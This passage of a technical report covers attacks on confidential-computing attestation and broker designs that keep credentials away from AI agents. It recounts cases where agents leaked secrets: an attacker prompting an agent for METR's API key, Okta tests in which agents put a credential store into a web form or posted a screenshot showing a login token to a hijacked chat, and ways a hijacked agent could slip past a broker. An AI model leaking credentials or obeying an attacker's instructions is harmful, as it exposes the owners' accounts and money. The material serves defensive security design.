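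The attacks exploit a design compromise in server processors. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the first SGX processors, made for PCs, could detect when someone had changed memory or replaced it with an older version, but they supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server versions dropped those checks to support up to a terabyte. They also use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

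In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that used these repetitions to recover the private key of Intel's quoting enclave from an SGX server with DDR4 memory. That key signs attestation reports (Keysight, 2025). Recovering it took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

TEE.fail, from the same universities later that month, worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered a machine's provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign reports in Intel's chain of trust. They could then certify a signing key of their own and forge both SGX and TDX reports. The machine had the status UpToDate in Intel's attestation system, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it.

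On AMD's newest servers, the team extracted a program's own signing keys, rather than AMD's attestation keys, from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine. This result is the more direct threat to a custodian that signs inside SEV-SNP, because the attacker gets the protected key without forging anything.

The other two attacks changed what the processor read from memory. Battering RAM, published in 2025 by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses on DDR4 servers. Intel acknowledges that the attack gave read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that an attacker could use either Battering RAM or WireTap against SGX attestation keys. DDR5's new command format blocks the redirection, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, gets around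 this by discarding some writes to memory while the program is running, so the processor reads old data as if it were current.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues started their own virtual machine on a TDX server and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false value. The attack worked without recovering an attestation key. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation looked the same afterwards. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

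Equipment costs have fallen far below earlier estimates. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of about $170,000 from earlier work, but built their own setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. KU Leuven puts the Battering RAM interposer at under €50. The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting labour and development. An attacker can install the DDRop board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system kernel. However, the host's administrator controls the kernel anyway.

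### How a forged report obtains a key

Consider the five-step release again, with an attacker who has recovered an attestation key from one Intel server. The attacker asks for P3, receives the challenge n, and generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop with the public half pk_A. They then sign the report

σ' = Sign_hw(m*, n, pk_A).

The signature is valid, n is fresh and the measurement is approved, so the key service returns Enc_{pk_A}(P3). The attacker decrypts it on the laptop, which has never run a TEE. The log shows a normal release to the reviewed program.

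The attacker may also need a login, such as the role in the AWS policy, but the measurement no longer protects the key. The attacked server doesn't have to belong to the owner or the owner's cloud provider. If the key service accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, the attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use forged reports against a data centre without ever entering it, so guards there make no difference.

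Chuang and colleagues used forged attestation to break TDX's guarantees for applications that rely on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running software in TDX. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the GPU check while running a web interface for language models outside any TEE. Users of such a service would have believed that the operator couldn't read their prompts. Unforgeable attestation would not have stopped their separate attack on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, because they took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key that all the nodes share.

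An attacker can use a forged report to extract credentials, so the owner has to replace every credential the key service might have released under the policy. Intel can revoke a certificate it knows is compromised, but the forged reports may show no sign of the compromise.

None of these attacks forged a report from a Nitro enclave. AWS signs those reports with keys under its own root certificate, so an attacker can't forge them with Intel's keys. An owner who relies on Nitro Enclaves has to trust AWS instead.

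### Attacks that needed only software

AMD's SEV-SNP has also failed against attackers without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host interferes with data routing inside the processor during startup, so that the table of memory ownership is never set up properly even though the processor reports that it is. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time and let the host read a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. AMD published firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another attack on the same internal routing that also produces forged attestation reports that pass as valid.

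StackWarp, an AMD hardware flaw that the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, let a host interfere with a program's execution inside a confidential virtual machine. The researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD rated the flaw medium severity (4.6 out of 10), but it was much more serious for a custodian that holds an RSA signing key. AMD had already released updates for most affected processors in July and October 2025.

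Because SEV-SNP reports include firmware version numbers, a key service can refuse machines that lack these updates. This check relies on the report's signing key, which the processor derives from a secret seed and the version numbers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone extracted the seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. With the seed, an attacker can compute the signing key for a newer version and make an outdated machine appear fully patched. The owner of a valuable credential should therefore exclude all Milan processors from the policy.

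### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results of the physical attacks. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. It noted that it had stated these limits in 2021 and said it would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fixes, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

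The reply accurately describes what the companies promised, but it fits badly with the usual reason for buying the technology. A cloud company normally owns the servers and runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues point out that, under SEV-SNP's threat model, the company is untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it looks after the hardware.

That split makes sense against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or an administrator who can log in to servers but can't enter the building, because neither can install an interposer. It makes no sense if the adversary is the cloud company itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list as threats technicians with access to the server racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a company to give them access. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, so the person the TEE is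 supposed to keep out has unlimited physical access to the machine.

Research on confidential AI often excludes physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of large generative models with TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, assumes that the attacker controls the host but can't tap its memory bus or swap its GPUs. Its guarantees hold in a data centre whose physical security the user trusts, but they don't cover the borrowed GPU attestation that TEE.fail demonstrated.

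New hardware would be the most complete remedy. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers suggested partial measures, including adding randomness to each encrypted block and encrypting the signature in the attestation report. Intel also offers a cryptographic integrity mode on recent processors, which helps against Battering RAM's redirection. In the DDRop experiments, this mode protected other people's virtual machines from tampering, but attackers could still forge the measurements of their own virtual machines.

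For now, an owner can restrict which machines may receive a key. Intel suggests that companies prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for them, and several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors or checks on their location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements by organisations for the same purpose. A forged report from an unlisted server would then fail. The operator of a listed server could still attack it, so the key's owner has to rely on the operator's honesty and physical security.

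An owner who doesn't trust the host's operator to that extent can keep the signing key in an HSM elsewhere and release only a short-lived login to the TEE. An attacker with a forged report would then get only a login that the owner can cancel.

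## Brokers that add the credential to an AI agent's request

Most web APIs accept only bearer credentials, so a custodian that withholds the credential from an agent has to send requests on the agent's behalf, as a broker does.

### One request through a broker

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and wants to open a pull request on GitHub. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It sends this request to the broker:

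```
POST /repos/ana/claims-app/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed

{"title": "Fix date parsing", "head": "fix-dates", "base": "main"}
```

The string `proxy-managed` is a placeholder that GitHub would reject. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, puts this string in the sandbox's environment because many libraries look for a key there, according to Docker's *Credentials*. The broker then does the following:

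1. It identifies the agent's session, from a login or from the connection that carried the request.
2. It compares the request with a rule. This agent's rule might allow only the host `api.github.com`, the method `POST` and the path `/repos/ana/claims-app/pulls`. A request to delete the project would fail because it uses the method `DELETE` and another path.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real GitHub token.
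4. It opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's certificate and sends the request.
5. It searches the reply for the token, removes any copy and passes the rest to the agent.

A broker receives the whole request, unlike a signing service that receives only a hash, so the broker's owner can write much more detailed rules. But the broker can't determine whether the code in a pull request is malicious.

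The broker has to read a request to add a header to it, but HTTPS normally prevents this because the agent encrypts the request for GitHub alone. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in sandboxes, can replace placeholders only if its proxy can read the unencrypted HTTP request. The agent can send plain HTTP to the broker over a local connection. Alternatively, the owner can make the sandbox trust the broker's certificate, so that the broker can decrypt each request and encrypt it again for the service. The second method doesn't work with programs that accept only the service's own certificate.

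### Secrets injected into the environment

Many products offer to "inject" secrets into an agent's sandbox, but the word has two meanings. A broker adds the credential to a request after it has left the sandbox. Other products copy the credential into an environment variable when the sandbox starts. This exports the credential, even if the original is stored in a secure vault. The table below is based on a comparison by agentkernel, a small sandbox project.

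| Method | Secret in the sandbox's memory | Agent can send it to an unapproved host | Secret in a saved copy of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Placeholder that a proxy replaces | No | No, only the placeholder | No, only the placeholder |
| Header that a proxy adds | No | No | No |

An owner can find out which kind of injection a product uses by printing the environment variables inside the sandbox. The test program in Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* automates this check. It confirms that the sandbox has no API key, tries and fails to reach the protected service directly, and then gets an answer by calling the service through the proxy with an invalid key.

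If an agent can read the real key, an attacker may be able to get it just by prompting the agent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a key this way in March. One of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server that also held METR's API key for publicly available models. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but a flaw in the AI-written web application silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and prompted an agent to reveal the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

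METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use large amounts of model time and produce many error messages. With a broker, the attacker couldn't have copied the key. They could still have sent requests through it, especially since they had added their own SSH key to the server, but those requests would have stopped when METR shut the server down. A broker could also have set a spending limit, which the developer didn't offer for this kind of key.

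Agents can also give away credentials that nobody asked for. In *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), researchers at the identity company Okta tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through messaging apps. They asked an agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, to fill in an enquiry form for an invented pie business. The agent put its entire credential store, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, in the email field.

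More careful models protected secrets better, but not reliably. In another test, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account and could use it to give orders to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had full access to the user's computer. It agreed to display a login token in a terminal window but not in the chat, because sending it there would be unsafe. The researchers then reset the agent, which erased its memory of the exchange, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot, which showed the token, to Telegram. A filter that searches outgoing text for the token would have missed it in an image.

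The Okta tests are demonstrations, so they don't show how often agents leak credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured leaks more broadly in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task, such as posting to a particular service. The team sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for credentials, ran suspicious skills with fake credentials in a monitored sandbox, and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 1,708 problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these 520, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

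Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 came from scripts that printed a credential while running, usually to help the developer find errors. In an ordinary program, that output might appear only on the developer's screen, but agent frameworks put it into the model's context, where anyone who can talk to the agent can ask about it. If a broker had supplied a placeholder instead of the credential, the scripts would have printed the placeholder.

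A broker wouldn't have helped with the 107 skills in which developers had written a credential directly into the code, because anyone who downloads such a skill gets the credential. After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, but more than 50 independent copies of the projects still contained credentials removed from the originals. Only the owner of a credential can revoke it and so make those copies harmless.

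### How AI companies keep credentials out of sandboxes

Anthropic originally ran all the parts of a hosted agent in one container, so code that Claude wrote ran beside the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic therefore moved the tokens out of the agent's reach. It had considered giving the agent tokens with fewer permissions, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them.

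Claude can use outside services through tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. When Claude calls one of these tools, a proxy takes a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and uses it to contact the service. Neither the sandbox nor the program that runs the model receives the credential.

For Git, Anthropic instead uses the project's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and then "wires" the token into Git's connection settings, so that the agent can push changes without handling the token. The token's safety depends on where those settings are stored. Git normally keeps a project's connection address in a plain text file inside the project folder. If the token were part of that address, any command in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic says its tokens are never reachable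 from the sandbox, which would require Git's traffic to pass through something outside the sandbox that adds the token.

OpenAI's hosted shell, in which a model can run commands, has no internet access by default. If the owner allows a domain that requires a credential, the model receives a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. A program outside the shell's container replaces the placeholder with the credential only in requests to approved destinations. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the credential never appears in the model's context.

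GitHub's Agentic Workflows run coding agents on GitHub's build machines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an isolated API proxy that holds the token for the AI model, while another container holds the token for GitHub. An agent in this arrangement wouldn't find the model token in its environment, whereas Claude Code did in Microsoft's study. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the project's files. The proxy and firewall are also privileged, so an attacker who took over either could undo much of the protection.

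Companies increasingly sell the same design as a feature. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a login for several coding agents that runs on the host, so the token never enters the sandbox. Vercel's sandbox firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. These are mostly the companies' descriptions of their own products. Pluto Security, a security vendor, tested Anthropic's service and confirmed that vault credentials stayed out of the sandbox. It also found that the sandbox could reach the whole internet unless the customer changed the default setting. With that default, a hijacked agent could not leak the vault credentials, but it could send an attacker any other data it had read.

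### Handing out short-lived tokens instead

A broker that forwards every request has to handle all the agent's traffic, and the agent can't work when the broker is down. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, therefore prefers another arrangement. CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it describes three ways of giving an agent access:

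| Model | What the agent receives | Hartman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | Only the service's reply | For high-security uses, or services without short-lived tokens |
| B: short-lived token | A new token with narrow permissions, valid for seconds to minutes | The main method |
| C: scheduled revocation | The long-lived credential, which the broker later revokes | Only for old services with no alternative |

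Only model A avoids export. In model B, an attacker who hijacks the agent can copy the token and use it elsewhere until it expires. In model C, the attacker gets the original credential, which works indefinitely if the revocation fails.

Hartman reduces the risk in model B with DPoP, a standard form of proof of possession. The agent generates a key pair, the broker arranges for the token to be tied to the public key, and the agent signs each request with the private key. An attacker can't use a stolen token without the private key, but can steal both if they are in the agent's memory. Keeping the private key in a separate daemon, much as ssh-agent does, would prevent an attacker from stealing the key but not from misusing it.

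DPoP works only if the receiving service checks the signature. Posta argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that Hartman's order of preference is backward for most companies, because GitHub's personal tokens and ordinary API keys work without this check, and most business applications don't make it. Posta's company sells a gateway that follows model A, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his objection is sound for services that accept any copy of a token. Model B makes more sense with a cloud provider that can issue a narrow token for one task, particularly if the agent must transfer large files.

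Posta also explains that if the gateway doesn't yet have a credential for GitHub, the agent's first call fails and returns a web address. The user opens it in a browser and approves access. The gateway then stores the resulting token under that user's name and adds it to later calls. This creates a database of every employee's tokens, which Posta concedes is a high-value target. Attackers had already used a compromised version of LiteLLM, a popular gateway to AI models, to collect credentials in March 2026.

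Hartman's draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and had not been revised by late August. The IETF has not endorsed it, but it still helps companies compare products labelled as credential brokers, since some of them implement model B and give the agent a working token.

### CapSeal

CapSeal (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) is a research prototype that applies stricter rules to both web requests and SSH. An agent must obtain permission for a particular kind of action before attempting it. The agent first opens a session with a broker on the same machine, and the broker uses the operating system to identify the connecting process. The agent then specifies a secret and the action it would use it for. If the owner's policy allows this, the broker returns a handle, an identifier for that permission.

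The handle works only within the session, so an attacker who copies it to another computer can't use it there. It also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Each use includes a sequence number, a random value and the time in milliseconds, so the broker can reject a recorded request that someone sends again.

For a web request, the handle specifies the method, host and path. The broker also limits the size of the request. It refuses any login header the agent supplies, because an injected prompt could contain an attacker's API key for an approved service, and the agent could use that key to upload data to the attacker's account. CapSeal then checks the body of the request against a schema, which defines the fields it may contain and the type of value in each. A schema for a model request might require a model name and a list of messages. If the body doesn't match, the broker stops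 before it uses the credential.

For SSH, CapSeal's broker makes the connection itself and runs a single command that fits an approved template. The example in the paper limits the command to three arguments and its output to 2,048 bytes. Jin and colleagues rejected a general signing service like ssh-agent because an AI agent could use it to log in and then run any command. The broker also compares the server's host key with a stored copy. It never forwards an SSH socket, so developers would have to change existing tools that depend on forwarding.

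Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent direct access to the credential. Their scripted tasks used prompts designed to make the agent reveal the credential, use it on the wrong host, or use it for a forbidden command.

| Measure | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key leaked (HTTP) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use (HTTP and SSH) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
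| Legitimate task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows a clear benefit, as both baselines revealed the API key in every trial and CapSeal never did. The other rows show no advantage for CapSeal, because the baselines got the same results. The test doesn't show that CapSeal prevents misuse. No unauthorised request succeeded even when the agent had direct access to the credential, so the attacks were too weak to tell the systems apart. The 95% confidence interval for unauthorised use runs from 0 to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials for each case.

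CapSeal's checks took very little time. They raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. For SSH, they added 0.208 milliseconds to a baseline of 7.470. The target servers were on the same machine and the SSH connection was already open, so these figures don't include the delay of an extra trip across a network. But a call to a real web service usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the checks themselves would be hard to notice.

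CapSeal assumes that the attacker does not have root access to the machine. Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in a TEE to reduce the risk from an attacker with root access, but their prototype doesn't use one.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

The data company Corvic tested its own commercial product, Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers ran code inside its sandbox and looked for credentials wherever an attacker might. They defined the expected result of each of 16 probes in advance, and all 16 results matched.

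In some of the probes, the researchers searched inside the sandbox and found no secret in its 20 environment variables or at 12 common locations for credential files. They also couldn't reach the addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds issue login tokens to programs running on their machines. To check that the vault worked, they sent GitHub a request without a credential. GitHub answered as though a known user had logged in, because the vault had added the token after the request left the program.

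Other probes tested whether the vault would send the token to the wrong place. The researchers called three echo services, websites that return whatever headers they receive, and none returned a token. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it lacked a credential, even though the sandbox had a GitHub connection at the time. The vault therefore didn't add the GitHub token to these requests to other hosts. The probes didn't test what the vault would do if GitHub's own reply contained the token, because the echo services were never approved destinations.

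The connection to FRED, a database of US economic statistics, failed to authenticate because the vault was set to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. It is still a practical problem, because an engineer whose agent can't log in may be tempted to paste the key into the prompt.

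Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 probes can't measure how often the vault fails. They didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. They also estimated how much the vault reduces various risks, scoring each from 1 to 25 based on the company's judgement rather than measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller reduction is plausible because a vault doesn't narrow the permissions of the token it protects.

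### Where brokers break

An approved service can return the credential to the agent in its reply. Some web servers answer the rarely used `TRACE` method by repeating the request, and some error pages quote the request's headers. An example in OpenAI's documentation approves the domain httpbin.org, an echo service, sends it a test secret, and asks the model to report what it sees. The model would see the secret unless OpenAI's substitution program also removes it from the reply. joe-b-security (2026) describes a coding agent that removes known secrets from each reply before saving it to the session's history. Like other filters, this catches only exact copies.

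Placeholders create a related problem if the broker replaces them everywhere. With Docker's custom secrets, the proxy substitutes the real value wherever the placeholder appears in traffic to the chosen domain, including the request body, where some services expect the key. But if the same domain lets users post comments, a hijacked agent could post the placeholder in a comment, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. The agent, or anyone else who can see the comment, could then read the key. Replacing the placeholder only in one named header or field avoids this.

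A redirect can cause a broker to send the credential to another host. Suppose an approved API has a page that redirects to any address given in the request. The agent requests that page with an attacker's address, the broker adds the key, and the API replies with a redirect. If the broker follows it automatically, it may send the key to the attacker. Python's `requests` library drops the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host, but keeps custom headers such as `x-api-key`. A broker should return the redirect to the agent instead of following it, so that any new request goes through the same checks as the first.

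The check of the host's name can also be too loose:

| Rule for the host | Name that also passes |
|---|---|
| Ends with `example.com` | `badexample.com` |
| Starts with `api.example.com` | `api.example.com.attacker.net` |
| Any subdomain of `example.com` | A subdomain on which a customer can run their own code |

The broker should parse the URL in the same way as the program that makes the connection, then compare the complete hostname. DNS rebinding can get around a check of the hostname's IP address. An attacker who controls the hostname makes it resolve to a harmless IP address when the broker checks it, then to the address of an internal machine when the broker connects a moment later. The broker can prevent this by looking up the hostname once and connecting to the IP address it checked. Verifying the server's certificate also protects the credential, because the wrong machine normally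 can't prove that it owns the hostname.

An agent that can reach services directly can bypass the broker's rules and log. It won't have the broker's credential, but it may have found another or received one from an attacker. Hartman therefore recommends blocking direct connections at the network instead of relying on the agent to use the broker. The coding agent that joe-b-security describes won't start with secrets unless its sandbox also blocks outside connections.

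Some services, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub, have endpoints that return new short-lived access tokens, which is how model B in CB4A works. If a broker allows every path on such a host, a hijacked agent can request a token and send it to an attacker. A filter that searches replies for the broker's credential won't catch the new token. The owner has to block these endpoints, or have the broker keep the new token and give the agent another placeholder.

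A hijacked agent can give an attacker lasting access even when the reply contains no secret. GitHub's API lets a user with the right permission add an SSH public key to their account. The agent could submit the attacker's public key through the broker, and the attacker could then log in with the matching private key, which they already have. Replacing the broker's token wouldn't remove the attacker's key from the account.

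## Restricting what each use of a credential can do

Attackers can do serious damage with a key that never leaves its custodian. At DigiNotar in 2011 and Bybit in 2025, they obtained signatures they should not have had, without copying a key.

### DigiNotar and Bybit

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It kept its signing keys in HSMs, in a room protected by a hand scanner and PIN codes, and two employees normally had to approve each certificate. But *Black Tulip* (2012), a report on the DigiNotar break-in by the security company Fox-IT, shows that the HSMs were not involved in that approval. Staff marked a request as approved in a database, and an employee then sent it to a server whose software signed it automatically. The software needed only an active key, which an employee switched on with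 a smartcard and PIN. Some keys stayed active because the servers used them to sign regular lists of cancelled certificates.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the signing network on 1 July and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July. Prins noted in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011), Fox-IT's interim report, that one password gave administrator access to all the signing servers and was weak enough to guess by brute force. Investigators identified 531 false certificates. An attacker used one, valid for all of Google's subdomains, to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

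DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it revealed 128 false certificates, which they cancelled. They missed the one for Google, which remained valid until 29 August. Its serial number was absent from the signing system's records. A working test would have shortened the attack but not stopped it. To stop it, DigiNotar needed to check approvals at the point of signing. The two employees who approved each request could have signed its website name and public key with their own smartcards. A device outside the compromised network could have verified those signatures before passing the request to the HSM.

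On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program would carry out any transaction with three valid signatures from Bybit's authorised signers, who prepared transactions on a website run by Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that North Korea's Lazarus group altered the website's code through a Safe developer's computer. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered code replaced five of the transaction's fields just before signing and restored the original values afterwards. Investigators found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

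The most important change was to the operation field, from 0, an ordinary call, to 1, a `delegatecall`. A `delegatecall` runs another program's code and lets that code change the wallet's data. The attackers' code had a function named `transfer` that overwrote the address of the program controlling the wallet instead of moving money. The attackers' own program then emptied the wallet.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the website showed the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' own wallets would have shown long strings of hexadecimal digits or, on some hardware devices, nothing readable. A careful signer with a suitable device could have noticed the 1, although Bybit had made a legitimate `delegatecall` only a month earlier. A wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers would have been a more reliable check, because it would have rejected the transaction despite the three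 valid signatures. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that compares transactions with a policy. It would have had to run before the signers signed, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar problem from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics. According to EPFL, the same directory contained the billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to change the file, even though the user did not.

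UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permissions and the user's. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users would have to supply a capability for the debugging file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't direct output there.

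A custodian is also a deputy, because it holds permissions that its callers lack. It has to check whether each caller is allowed to request the specific payment, because the custodian itself is always allowed to send it. This check isn't enough when the caller is an AI agent, because an agent that is allowed to make payments may follow a sentence in a stranger's letter when choosing who gets the money.

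### Limits on destination, quantity and time

In the last phase of the insurance job, the agent might send about 40 payments a night to a bank through a broker, none above €2,000. The weakest way for the owner to restrict these payments is to allow only `POST` requests to the bank's payment URL. This prevents the agent from changing the account's settings. But a payment to an attacker uses the same method and URL as a genuine one, so the broker also has to check the recipient's account number against a list of claimants' accounts that the agent can't edit.

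A quota limits the damage from requests that pass these checks. A common kind of rate limit allows b operations at once and then r more per hour, so a caller can make at most

b + rt

operations in t hours. With b = 10 and r = 5, an attacker who controls the agent for eight hours can make 50 payments and steal up to €100,000. A separate limit of €60,000 on the night's total would reduce the loss further. The custodian must store these counts where an attacker can't roll them back.

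Quotas work best when each operation can do only limited harm. They would have made little difference at DigiNotar, where one certificate was enough to intercept traffic, or at Bybit, where one transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet.

Expiry times limit how long a stolen credential works. Vault can create a new database login for each job and delete it when the job's time runs out. The database's log then shows which job made each query, and the owner can cancel one job's login without interrupting the others. But, as with ssh-agent's lifetime constraint, an expiry time hardly limits the number of operations, and an attacker with ten minutes left on a login might copy a whole customer table. If the attacker still controls the agent when the login expires, they can have it request another.

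### Macaroons and sender-constrained tokens

An agent may need to pass part of its authority to another agent. With an ordinary token, it either passes on everything it can do or asks the service for a narrower token. A macaroon, a kind of token introduced in 2014, lets the agent narrow the token itself. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier id, and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

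It gives the agent id and s₀. To add a restriction c₁, such as "claim 7741 only", the agent computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and passes on id, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀. The second agent can add another restriction c₂ in the same way. To remove c₁ it would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. When the service receives the token, it recomputes the chain from K and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

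In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) consider macaroons a natural fit for chains of agents, because each holder can narrow the authority but not widen it. However, a basic macaroon is still a bearer credential, and the service has to support the format.

Sender-constrained tokens work only for the holder of a particular private key. With DPoP, which Hartman's draft uses, the caller signs each request with that key. With mutual TLS, the caller uses the key when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service checks that the token is bound to the same key.

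Neither method restricts a hijacked agent that still has access to the key. A DPoP signature covers a request's method and web address but not its body, so the agent can produce a valid signature for a payment to the attacker's account.

### Approval by a person

A person who approves a payment can compare it with information the attacker doesn't control, such as the original claim. Factotum and ssh-agent can ask for confirmation before they use a key, but a click on "yes" leaves nothing that another component can check later. DigiNotar's approvals had the same weakness, because its signing software couldn't distinguish an approved request from an intruder's.

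With operation binding, the approver signs an exact description of one operation, and the custodian checks that signature before using the credential. Yu and colleagues' SUDP protocol, which also protects the custodian's stored secrets, is a detailed design for doing this with AI agents.

### How SUDP works

SUDP has four parties. The requester, usually an AI agent, proposes an operation. The authoriser, usually a person with a phone or a security key, approves or refuses it. The custodian holds the credential and performs the operation. The environment is the outside service, such as a bank, which needs no changes because it receives an ordinary request with an ordinary credential.

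Yu and colleagues set out seven properties that such a system should have:

| Property | Requirement | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation verifiability | Every operation has an approval that others can trace to the authoriser | Misuse |
| Operation binding | An approval works for one exact operation | Misuse |
| Use boundedness | The custodian stays within the approved number of uses and time limit | Misuse |
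| Confidentiality under requester compromise | A hijacked agent can't obtain the credential | Extraction through the agent |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | The custodian's stored data doesn't reveal the credential | Extraction from disk |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | The custodian's working memory doesn't reveal the credential | Extraction from memory |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is useless in other periods | Later use after extraction |

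The approval covers an operation o = (act, bind, valid). For one insurance payment, o might contain:

```
act:   type = use
       target = bank-token
       scope = POST /payments, claim 7741, EUR 480.00,
               account 40213019
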